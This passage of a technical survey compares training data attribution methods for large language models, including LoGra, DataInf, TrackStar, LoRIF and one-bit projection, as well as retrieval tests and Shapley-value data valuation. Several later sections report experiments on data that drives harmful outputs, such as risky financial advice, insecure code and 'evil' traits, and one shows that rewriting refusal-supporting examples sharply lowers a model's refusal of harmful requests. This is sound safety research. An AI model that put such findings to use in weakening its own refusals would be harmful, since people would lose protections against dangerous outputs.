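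*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou et al., 2026) works out how much error each step of TRAK adds. The error from the linear approximation can be as large as the influence itself, while the leave-one-out formula adds almost none. Projection adds error because, once the gradients are rescaled for curvature, it restricts them to a random k-dimensional part of a d-dimensional space. This multiplies an example's score on itself by k/d, but the score between two unrelated examples by only √(k/d). Keeping one dimension in a hundred therefore divides the important scores by 100 and the irrelevant ones by 10.

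They also simulated a classifier with 200 parameters and divided the 5th percentile of scores for identical pairs by the 95th percentile for unrelated pairs. The ratio was 1.66 for true influence, 1.42 with 150 dimensions, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20. A ratio below 1 means that the two groups overlap. With enough dimensions, TRAK can thus separate very influential examples from negligible ones, but its exact ranking is unreliable. The proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most language models.

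### LoGra

The projection matrix P is itself very large. Reducing the gradient of one 4,096 × 4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers requires a P with 69 billion entries. For a whole 8-billion-parameter model, keeping a similar number of coordinates, Choe and colleagues estimate its size at 128 TB. A program can regenerate the matrix in pieces instead of storing it, but the computation still grows with k. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) offers structured projections whose running time stays constant as k grows.

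LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, uses the same fact as K-FAC: a layer's gradient is a sum of outer products of input activations a and output gradients δ, one per token. It projects the two separately:

$$(P_{in}\otimes P_{out})\sum_t a_t\otimes\delta_t=\sum_t (P_{in}a_t)\otimes(P_{out}\delta_t)$$

If each of the two projection matrices keeps 64 dimensions, a 4,096 × 4,096 gradient becomes 64 × 64, which is 4,096 times smaller. At that ratio, the 16 petabytes for a million examples would shrink to about 4 terabytes. The projection matrices together have about half a million entries, and the program never forms the full gradient.

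LoGra adds a small side branch to each layer, much like LoRA's. The branch applies P_in, then a 64 × 64 matrix of zeros, then the transpose of P_out. The zeros leave the model's outputs unchanged, and the gradient with respect to that matrix is exactly the projected gradient. LoGra can also compute and invert the curvature of each layer's projected gradients directly, without K-FAC's independence assumption.

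Choe and colleagues justify projection by comparing it to damping. Suppose the coordinates c of each gradient along the Hessian's eigenvectors are scaled by the square root of the curvature, so that their average square is about 1. Then

$$g_q^{\top}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i=\sum_j\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}\,c_{q,j}\,c_{i,j}$$

where h_j is the curvature in direction j. Damping gradually fades out the flat directions, and keeping only the sharpest ones cuts them off abruptly. This is an argument for choosing the projection from the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors, a version called LoGra-PCA. It gives little support to a random projection, which has no preference for sharp directions. Yet the random version did better on GPT-2, and Choe and colleagues used it for their large models. They suspect that their K-FAC fit was poor because it ignored the sharing of weights across tokens.

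The tests of LoGra used a small network for clothing images, a CIFAR-10 image classifier, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and involved retraining models up to 1,800 times. One test measured the linear datamodelling score. The other removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model, and measured how much its output changed. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than gradient dot products, representation similarity and, on the image tasks, single-model TRAK.

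The gain in speed is much larger than the loss in accuracy. On one A100 GPU, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, LoGra processed about 4,700 tokens per second, finishing in two and a half days and writing 3.5 TB to disk. It then scored 79,004 pairs of training text and query per second using 15 GB of GPU memory, while EK-FAC scored 12.2 pairs per second using 75 GB. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours for 256 queries, while LoGra would need under two hours at its measured rate. LoGra was about 6,500 times faster when it handled 256 queries at once, and 131 times faster when it handled four at a time, as EK-FAC did.

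### DataInf

Even with LoRA at r = 4, the curvature matrix for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer's 32,768 trainable numbers would have a billion entries. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid that matrix by swapping the order of averaging and inverting:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

Each matrix on the right has an exact inverse that takes one line to write down, by the Sherman–Morrison formula. In this report's sign convention, which is the opposite of theirs, example k's score in one layer is

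$$\mathcal{I}(k,q)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(g_q^{\top}g_k-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(g_q^{\top}g_i)(g_i^{\top}g_k)}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right)$$

The total score is the sum of the layers' scores. DataInf thus takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the example's gradient, then subtracts a correction for what the two have in common with the rest of the training set. It needs no iteration, and its computation grows only linearly with the number of examples and parameters. The gradients come from the real training labels, so even the left-hand side of the swap is not quite the Gauss–Newton matrix.

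Averaging the inverses instead of inverting the average can be badly wrong when few examples account for a direction's curvature. Suppose one example in a hundred has a squared gradient of 100 along some direction, the others have zero, and the damping is 0.1. The average curvature is 1, so the correct factor is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Averaging the inverses gives about 9.9, as if the direction were almost flat.

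The correction also removes less than the full weight of a single direction in total across a layer, however many parameters the layer has, so at most one direction per layer can lose half or more of its weight. That may be adequate for a very small layer, but it cannot reproduce the curvature of one with thousands of sharp directions. Kwon and colleagues prove a worst-case error bound that grows with the square of the number of parameters in the layer, and recommend the method for LoRA for this reason.

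Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for the exact calculation, on four classification tasks with a fifth of the labels flipped. On one task with r = 1, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those from the exact damped formula, compared with 0.50 for the gradient dot product and 0.45 for ten steps of LiSSA. The correlation generally fell as r rose to 4. On another task, DataInf computed 4,500 scores in 13 seconds, whereas the exact formula took over three hours. They also applied DataInf to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 900 examples, but did not check any of the scores against retraining.

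### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire pretraining set. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and built an index of all of it. Their method, TrackStar, turns each training passage or query z into

$$\phi(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

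and scores a pair by the cosine between the two vectors. V holds the average squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimiser had already estimated during training. Dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating the projection. P is a two-sided random projection like LoGra's, an idea that Pruthi and colleagues had described in 2020, and it keeps 65,536 numbers.

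R approximates the curvature of the projected gradients. Chang and colleagues mix two estimates:

$$R=\mu R_{\text{query}}+(1-\mu)R_{\text{train}}$$

The query part reduces the weight of whatever all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. Setting μ to 0.90 or 0.99 reduced the weight of about a thousand components. A passage's score therefore depends on which other queries the investigator asks. Like other normalised scores, it does not estimate a leave-one-out effect.

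Nobody can retrain such a model once per example, so Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch test, which needs less compute. They took one more training step on a retrieved example and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose, averaging over the top ten examples for each of 5,415 factual queries. In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, examples retrieved using projected dot products raised the probability by 0.35 percentage points. Normalisation increased this gain to 0.65, adding a curvature estimate based only on the training gradients increased it to 0.85, and the full method reached 0.90. Examples chosen by TRAK slightly lowered the probability.

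On the whole of C4, the full method reached 2.11 points. Without R it reached 1.95, but without R or normalisation it reached only 0.04, largely because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked highest. Normalisation clearly matters at this scale, but the small contribution of R is harder to interpret, because a single training step mostly moves the model along sharp directions and cannot show the slower effects that the inverse Hessian is meant to capture.

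The index took up 87 TB, or about 240 KB per passage. Accuracy had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. It was still rising for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Chang and colleagues could not use more dimensions because of storage limits.

### LoRIF

Larger projections make scores more accurate but take longer to load. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that loading the stored gradients took 96% of the time in a LoGra search with GPT-2. LoRIF, short for low-rank influence functions, makes two further approximations to reduce the loading time.

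LoRIF replaces each projected gradient matrix with the product of two thin matrices of rank c. With c = 1, a 64 × 64 gradient becomes two vectors of 64 numbers, which is 32 times smaller. Li and colleagues found it better to use the saved space for a larger projection than for a higher rank. For the curvature, LoRIF finds the r sharpest directions of the projected gradients and computes the correct damped factor, 1/(h + λ), for each. It uses 1/λ for all other directions, whereas Arnoldi iteration drops them.

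Li and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 with 233,000 training sequences:

| Method | Linear datamodelling score | Storage | Time for a batch of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 GB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 GB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GB | 26 seconds |

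EK-FAC stores only its curvature statistics and recomputes the gradients, so it needs little storage but takes a long time to run. TrackStar scored 0.262 with the same storage as the large LoGra index.

In a rarer and more direct test, Li and colleagues removed 50 examples one at a time from a training set of 1,024, with 50 paired random seeds. The rank correlation with the measured leave-one-out effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra, so even in this controlled setting the scores order individual examples only loosely.

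The LoRIF paper used the tail-patch test for larger models. On Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, LoRIF nearly matched LoGra, scoring 0.50 points to LoGra's 0.55, with a twentieth of the storage. With a larger projection, it scored 0.99 and still needed less than half of LoGra's storage. On the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model and its fine-tuning data, LoRIF scored 0.39 points and LoGra 0.18. The paper's largest corpus had 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, about a hundredth of the number of passages in C4.

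### One-bit projection

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, save space on each stored number as well as on the number of coordinates. Their method, EOGP, processes each weight matrix's gradient in three steps:

1. Express the gradient along the EK-FAC eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, up to 262,144 of them, and divide each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue plus λ.
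2. Use principal component analysis on a sample of training gradients to find the directions along which these coordinates are largest on average, and keep perhaps 2,048 of them.
3. Store only the sign of each remaining coordinate, with one shared scale equal to their average size.

For example, the coordinates (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, −0.5) become (+, −, +, −) with a scale of 0.5. The query keeps its exact coordinates. If the query is (1, 0, 1, 1), the stored version gives a score of 0.5 instead of the exact 0.8. Such errors tend to average out over thousands of coordinates. Sixteen signs fit in the space of one 16-bit number.

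A proof by Heo and colleagues supports the choice of directions in the second step. It shows that if one could apply principal component analysis to the full rescaled gradients, no other linear compression to k numbers would have a lower worst-case error over unknown future queries, averaged over the training examples. EOGP approximates this analysis by searching only within the EK-FAC directions it kept.

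On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per example predicted the results of retraining better than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method did with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, EOGP came close to uncompressed K-FAC scores. An uncompressed gradient took 162 MB.

For Olmo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues could check only how closely the compressed scores matched EK-FAC's ranking of 1,000 candidate examples. EOGP agreed with EK-FAC better than the other methods did at the same storage. This comparison favours EOGP because it is built from EK-FAC, but on the 7-billion-parameter model EOGP still agreed better after two of the other methods were given the same EK-FAC rescaling. Agreement with EK-FAC seems to be a reasonable stand-in for retraining, since across 28 configurations on GPT-2, agreement on the top 20 examples had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the linear datamodelling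 score.

At 2,048 coordinates per weight matrix, each example for the 32-billion-parameter model takes up 116 KB instead of 62 GB. The matrices for the second step add 481 GB in total, so they take up more space than the examples until the index holds about 4 million examples. Even with compression, building the index requires a first pass over the data, which takes a quarter of a second per example on one B200 processor, or nearly three days for a million examples.

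The accuracy figures below come from different tests and are comparable only where the measure, model and data match.

| Method | Stored per example | Treatment of curvature | Largest model and corpus | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | One projected gradient per trained model | Gauss–Newton matrix in the projected space | 300 million parameters; fine-tuning data | Similar to datamodels on small models |
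| LoGra | A small matrix per layer | Projected Fisher matrix for each layer | 8 billion; 1 billion tokens | Linear datamodelling score 0.312 on GPT-2 |
| DataInf | Nothing, or the LoRA gradient | Average of single-example inverses | 13 billion with LoRA; 900 examples | Correlation of 0.64 with the exact formula on one task |
| TrackStar | 65,536 numbers | Optimiser statistics and a mixed projected matrix | 8 billion; 365 million passages | Tail-patch gain of 2.11 points |
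| LoRIF | Two thin matrices per layer | Sharpest r directions; the rest treated as flat | 70 billion; 3.8 million examples | 0.343 on GPT-2; 0.397 against leave-one-out effects |
| One-bit projection | One bit per coordinate and a scale per weight matrix | EK-FAC rescaling before compression | 32 billion; 1,000 candidates in the ranking test | Better than its rivals on GPT-2 with a sixteenth of the storage |

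## Tests of whether high-scoring examples are the relevant ones

Researchers test whether an attribution method has found the right training examples in three ways. The first is to check whether its scores predict how the model's behaviour on the query changes after retraining on different data, using the linear datamodelling score or leave-one-out retraining. The second is to check whether the top-ranked texts state the fact, or contain the pattern, that the query depends on. The third is to remove, repeat or edit the top-ranked examples and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the expected direction.

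A method can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose 1,000 training sentences state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A keyword search does well at retrieving them, but removing its top ten results changes almost nothing because 990 similar sentences remain. A method that predicted leave-one-out effects perfectly would give each of the 1,000 sentences a score near zero, and might rank a text that never mentions Warsaw above them.

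### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues built a retrieval test that uses retraining to establish which training sentences are relevant. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and separated the sentences that have it from the rest of the corpus. They then trained one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another, with the same starting parameters, only on the rest. They kept a query only if the first model got it right and the second got it wrong, which suggests that the first model learned the answer from the separated sentences. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each query had the property.

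Each grammatical query is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the wrong one, which cancels much of what the two have in common. They tested four patterns:

- "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
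- reflexive pronouns, as in the example of the boy
- "which" questions, where "Which girls ran?" is correct and "Which ran girls?" is not
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question

The largest models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and the search covered a sample of 5 million sentences.

| Pattern | Accuracy with and without its sentences | Queries kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
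|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 98%, 91% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 86%, 54% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "Which" questions | 59%, 45% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75%, 50% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

The last three columns give precision at 10. For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, a sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both entities. The best precision for facts was 35% with the same corpus and 26% with a model trained on Wikipedia. These figures are based on only 52 and 261 facts, because filtering rarely made the model forget.

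BM25, a standard keyword-search score based on shared words, found reflexive pronouns with 100% precision, matched the best influence method on "which" questions, and did worse on everything else. But Sindlinger and colleagues had identified the reflexive sentences by searching for the pronouns, and the two sentences in each query differ only in the pronoun, so keyword search could hardly miss them. For facts, subtracting the incorrect sentence's score hurts BM25, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so it looks for France and ignores Paris. It did substantially better when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

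An investigator studying a real output seldom has a matching wrong sentence to subtract. Using only the correct sentence made little difference to the influence rankings for "there", "which" questions and facts, but it substantially lowered precision for reflexives and polarity items. The figures of 30% and 51% are therefore optimistic for ordinary use. The figure for "which" questions is also uncertain because, when the researchers checked the filter for this pattern by hand, it found 62% of the true examples, and 62% of the sentences it flagged were true examples.

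High precision could mean only that the top sentences resemble the query. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues compared the queries they had kept with queries the model had not learned from the separated sentences. Precision was higher on the learned queries in nearly all comparisons, so the scores seem to reflect what the model learned. The gap was small for reflexives and "which" questions.

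### The other high-scoring examples

Many of the misses contained part of the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to an earlier noun of the right gender. For polarity items, some top sentences had a negation without a polarity item, or the reverse. These partial matches explain why precision on reflexives was much higher for models trained on less text, since the larger models drew on a wider range of related sentences.

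Most of the hits were very close to the query. With K-FAC and the largest model, 96% of the hits for reflexives contained the same pronoun as the query. Polarity items were the most varied, with 17% of hits using a different item, such as "ever" for a query about "at all".

For factual queries to the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences scored highest with K-FAC mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Others stated the same relation about a different entity, such as the capital of Germany for a query about France, or contained a phrase such as "capital of" with neither entity. A model can learn from such sentences that Paris is a common answer, or what kind of word follows "capital of", without learning the fact. This may well be how the model answers some of these questions, but the list would not help a user looking for a source to cite.

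Earlier comparisons, which Sindlinger and colleagues summarise, found the same weakness. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on facts it did not already know, and BM25 found the relevant training examples better than TracIn did. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. TrackStar also did worse than BM25 at finding passages that state the fact, despite its gains in the tail-patch test. Keyword search is the better first choice for finding a source, but these results do not show that it finds the texts with the greatest effect on the model.

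### Does better curvature help?

K-FAC was the most precise method on all four grammatical patterns, while TrackStar was best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Sindlinger and colleagues call gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, consistently the weakest method, but in their results it scored 37% on "which" questions and TrackStar only 15%. TrackStar may have scored poorly there because it reduces the weight of whatever the queries share, which includes the pattern under study.

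*Better Hessians Matter* also found that closer approximations to the Hessian predicted retraining better in small networks trained on digits. The eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC helped in those networks, although EK-FAC still misses interactions between K-FAC's directions. In the language models of Sindlinger and colleagues, the correction raised average precision at 10 only from 55.9% to 56.1%, and the K-FAC and EK-FAC scores were almost identical, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

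These findings are compatible because predicting the result of removing half the data requires reasonable scores for every example, whereas precision at 10 depends only on the ten highest-scoring examples. Sindlinger and colleagues also compressed each gradient and normalised its length, which may have hidden some of the benefit. How they applied K-FAC mattered more than the correction itself. Scores from query batching, the method Grosse and colleagues used to scan millions of sequences, had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the compressed scores. However, in a small check with 16 queries per pattern, the precision of query batching was at most six percentage points below the best.

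In fine-tuning, curvature sometimes makes no difference. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Jaburi and colleagues (2025) in which replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix often did as well as EK-FAC. This may be because fine-tuning is short, and a plain dot product describes short training fairly well. They also cite Quirke and colleagues (2026), who found that K-FAC and EK-FAC agreed with leave-one-out effects better than TrackStar did. For pretraining queries, the evidence supports using K-FAC over a plain dot product, but it doesn't show that a more exact Hessian would bring more relevant texts to the top.

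### Removing influential examples

Testing whether "the boy hurt his knee" helps a model learn reflexives requires changing the training data and retraining. Dai and colleagues tested this kind of indirect evidence for 15 grammatical patterns, using models with 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they computed normalised EK-FAC scores and used hand-written rules to set aside every sentence that contained the pattern itself. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting parameters with the data in the same order.

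Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns in all five starting models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less than removing the high-scoring ones. The effect was specific to each pattern, since removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another pattern's.

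All 60,000 sentences would have counted as misses in a retrieval test. Before Dai and colleagues set any sentences aside, a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential contained the pattern itself. The rest often had part of the pattern's structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has a subject and a reflexive but lacks the relative clause found in the test sentences. Low precision is therefore weak evidence that an influence method has failed.

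However, the result concerns large groups of sentences, and doesn't show that any one sentence mattered or that the scores predict the size of the drop. The drops were generally largest for patterns the models had barely learned, including one on which accuracy started at only 31%. Since the test pairs came from the same templates as the queries, some of the removed sentences may have helped the models with the templates' wording instead of the grammar.

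Removing examples can also change when a model learns something without changing whether it learns it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, small components that copy earlier patterns. If "A B" has appeared in a text and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely. They replaced the query's loss with a measure of how well the head does this, and calculated the gradients and curvature only for the head's parameters. They changed the training data of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters during the stage of pretraining in which the heads appear.

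Removing up to 10% of the training samples, chosen by influence, made the heads form later, and duplicating those samples made them form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and database rows. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all the models, and they also began to form when Chen and colleagues ignored the gradients from a random 95% of samples. The high-influence samples therefore affect how quickly the heads form, but a test on the finished model alone could easily have missed this effect.

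Removal has been much less successful in fine-tuning, including in LoRA experiments on harmful and backdoored data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee used LoRA to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples as ranked by EK-FAC, a language-model judge or methods based on the model's activations. This generally worked no better than removing examples at random, except for refusals of harmful requests. Phrases about valid feelings appeared in only about 0.2% of the training documents, yet removing 10% of the documents left the behaviour as common as before.

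The fine-tuning examples may not have caused the behaviours. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours, and Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in earlier training as part of acting like an assistant. If so, no ranking of the fine-tuning data could make removal work, and the failure is weak evidence about the quality of the scores. Dai and colleagues trained from scratch, so they could remove the data that had taught the pattern.

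In a second experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave harmful answers to 18.7% of unrelated test questions. Removing half the data at random lowered this to 13.9%, and removing the half with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to 12.2%. Using a linear classifier on the model's activations to choose what to remove lowered it to 2.7%, and using the language-model judge lowered it to zero. Only 71% of the examples that EK-FAC selected were risky advice. EK-FAC's weak result is harder to excuse here than in the earlier experiment, because the responsible data was in the training set and easy to recognise.

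### Rewriting instead of removing

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether influential examples are poor targets or whether removal is a poor way to use them. They studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen or weaken abstention. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

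Deleting the high-scoring examples or doubling their weight had small effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights did no better. Influence scores are meant to predict the effects of such changes, so this result counts against them. Rewriting the examples' answers worked much better. Abstention rose when the new answers declined the question and fell when they attempted it. Both changes were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

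The formula makes the difference less surprising. Replacing an answer removes one gradient and adds another. If g̃ᵢ is the gradient with the new answer, the predicted fall in the query's loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,g_q^{\top}H^{-1}\big(\tilde g_i-g_i\big)$$

The original score contains only gᵢ. An example that has little effect now can have a large effect with a different answer, just as a value equal to the mean has no influence until somebody changes it. Luo and colleagues therefore used the score to choose where to intervene, a task it was not designed for, and did not use it to predict the result.

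Much of the effect also comes from the rewriting itself. In a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model initially scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. Deleting examples from either end of the ranking lowered the score only to 0.825. Rewriting random examples to comply with requests lowered it to 0.631, and rewriting the examples that had most supported refusal lowered it to 0.416. On another set of harmful prompts, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting influential ones (0.346 versus 0.334). Rewriting examples in the opposite direction made the model safer but also made it refuse many more harmless requests.

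### Concept Influence

Another way to get more relevant examples is to change the query. The loss on one harmful answer depends on all its words, including those that have nothing to do with the harm. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace this loss with a direction v in the activations of one layer, chosen to represent a trait such as "evil". If a(x, θ) is the layer's activation vector for a test input x, the strength of the concept is

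$$f_v(x,\theta)=v^{\top}a(x,\theta)$$

and a training example's score is

$$\mathcal{I}_v(i)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

With the minus sign, a positive score means that giving the example more weight strengthens the concept. The EK-FAC curvature calculation stays the same.

In one case, the test output was a violent plan for revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave high scores to data about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. In their main tests, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, misaligned opinions or wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They then removed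 the highest-scoring examples and retrained the models. On all four datasets, removing the examples selected by Concept Influence reduced the corresponding trait more than removing those selected by ordinary influence functions.

They also derived faster versions. One replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, drops the remaining dependence on the parameters, and compares activations directly:

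$$v^{\top}\big[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\big]$$

Here yᵢ is the training answer to prompt xᵢ, and yᵢ′ is the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning. The fastest version, the vector filter, leaves out the second term and measures only how strongly the training example expresses the concept. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the version that uses the difference between answers took 142 seconds, and Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the EK-FAC fit. The derivation discards so much that the fast versions are better understood as separate methods than as close approximations.

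Vector filters work well when the training data resembles the behaviour under test. On the wrong mathematics solutions, which look nothing like an "evil" answer, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, but the gradient methods still found the responsible examples. On OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as the full dataset, 67, and cut the score for harmful behaviour from about 2.3 to 0.8 on a scale of 100.

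## From influence scores to the value of data

Data valuation assigns each training example or source a number for how much it contributes to a stated measure of model performance. This measure, the utility U(S), is usually the accuracy or negative loss, on a held-out validation set, of a model trained on the data in S. A collection of French recipes may be valuable to a model tested on French but worthless to one tested on algebra. As Deng and colleagues point out, the choice of validation set can change the values considerably.

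A training example's influence on a single output differs from its value. A text that repeats a popular myth can have a high score for an answer that states the myth, yet lower the model's accuracy on factual questions. When the query is the average validation loss, an example's influence score divided by N estimates how much utility would be lost without it, which is one of several ways to define value.

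### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The leave-one-out value of source i is its leave-one-out effect on the utility of the full dataset D:

$$v_i=U(D)-U(D\setminus\{i\})$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among players. It averages what source i adds to every possible subset of the other sources:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}\\|S|=k-1}}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big]$$

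Equivalently, one can add the sources one at a time in a random order, retrain after each addition, and record how much each source contributes. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders.

Suppose there are three data sources, A, B and C, and that A and B are duplicates. Training on A, B or both raises accuracy by 12 points. Training on C alone raises it by 9 points, and training on C together with A, B or both raises it by 18.

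| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Shapley value (average) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Leave-one-out assigns each duplicate a value of zero because the other can replace it. Its values account for only 6 of the 18 points. The Shapley value divides the credit for the duplicates equally between them and accounts for all 18 points.

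The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. A source that never changes the utility gets zero. Two sources get the same value if they add the same amount to every set of other sources. If the utility is the sum of two measures, each source's value is the sum of its values under those measures. The values of all sources add up to the total utility. Leave-one-out satisfies the first three conditions but not the last.

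The drawback is the number of training runs. With 20 sources, there are about a million subsets to train on, and each further source doubles that number. Sampling random orders requires fewer runs, but still far too many for a large language model.

### Why influence scores do not simply add up

Influence functions estimate the effect of a group by adding its members' scores. This assumes that no example changes what another contributes, which is false for duplicates.

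Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and its validation loss is ½(θ − 2)², which starts at 2. Adding either of two identical examples to the training set would raise θ by 1. The gradient of the validation loss at θ = 0 is −2, so the influence estimate is that each example lowers the loss by 2 and that both together lower it by 4. The first example actually lowers the loss by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, for a total of 2, which is the most the loss can fall.

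Heo and colleagues correct for this by including the curvature of the validation loss. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ be the parameter shift associated with example i, and let g_v and H_v be the gradient and Hessian of the validation loss. Removing a group S then changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}g_v^{\top}u_i+\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_v\,u_j$$

The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. The second has an entry for each pair of examples, and the entry is positive if the two shift the model in similar directions, as measured by H_v. When a group is added instead of removed, the first term changes sign but the second does not, so the value of similar examples together is less than the sum of their separate values. In the one-parameter model, the second term is 0.5 for one example and 2 for both, which gives the correct falls of 1.5 and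 2.

The estimator still approximates the parameter shift linearly, so its predictions can be wrong even with the curvature term. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, removing the 10 does not change the loss, but the estimator predicts a change of −1.5 without the curvature term and −0.375 with it.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining on six combinations of small models and datasets. They chose groups of similar examples because adding scores works badly for such groups. Their estimator had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, up to 0.67 above that of the plain sum.

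They also used the interaction-aware method to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, with gradients compressed by LoGra. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of about 270,000 examples, adding one at a time and penalising each candidate for its overlap with those already chosen. The resulting models averaged 66.85 across the tasks, compared with 63.00 for random selection and 57.31 for the examples with the highest individual influence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selecting by individual influence scored 19.35, far below the 46.75 from random selection. The interaction-aware method scored 52.69 on GSM8K, but a search for examples with similar representations did better, at 58.44.

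### In-Run Data Shapley

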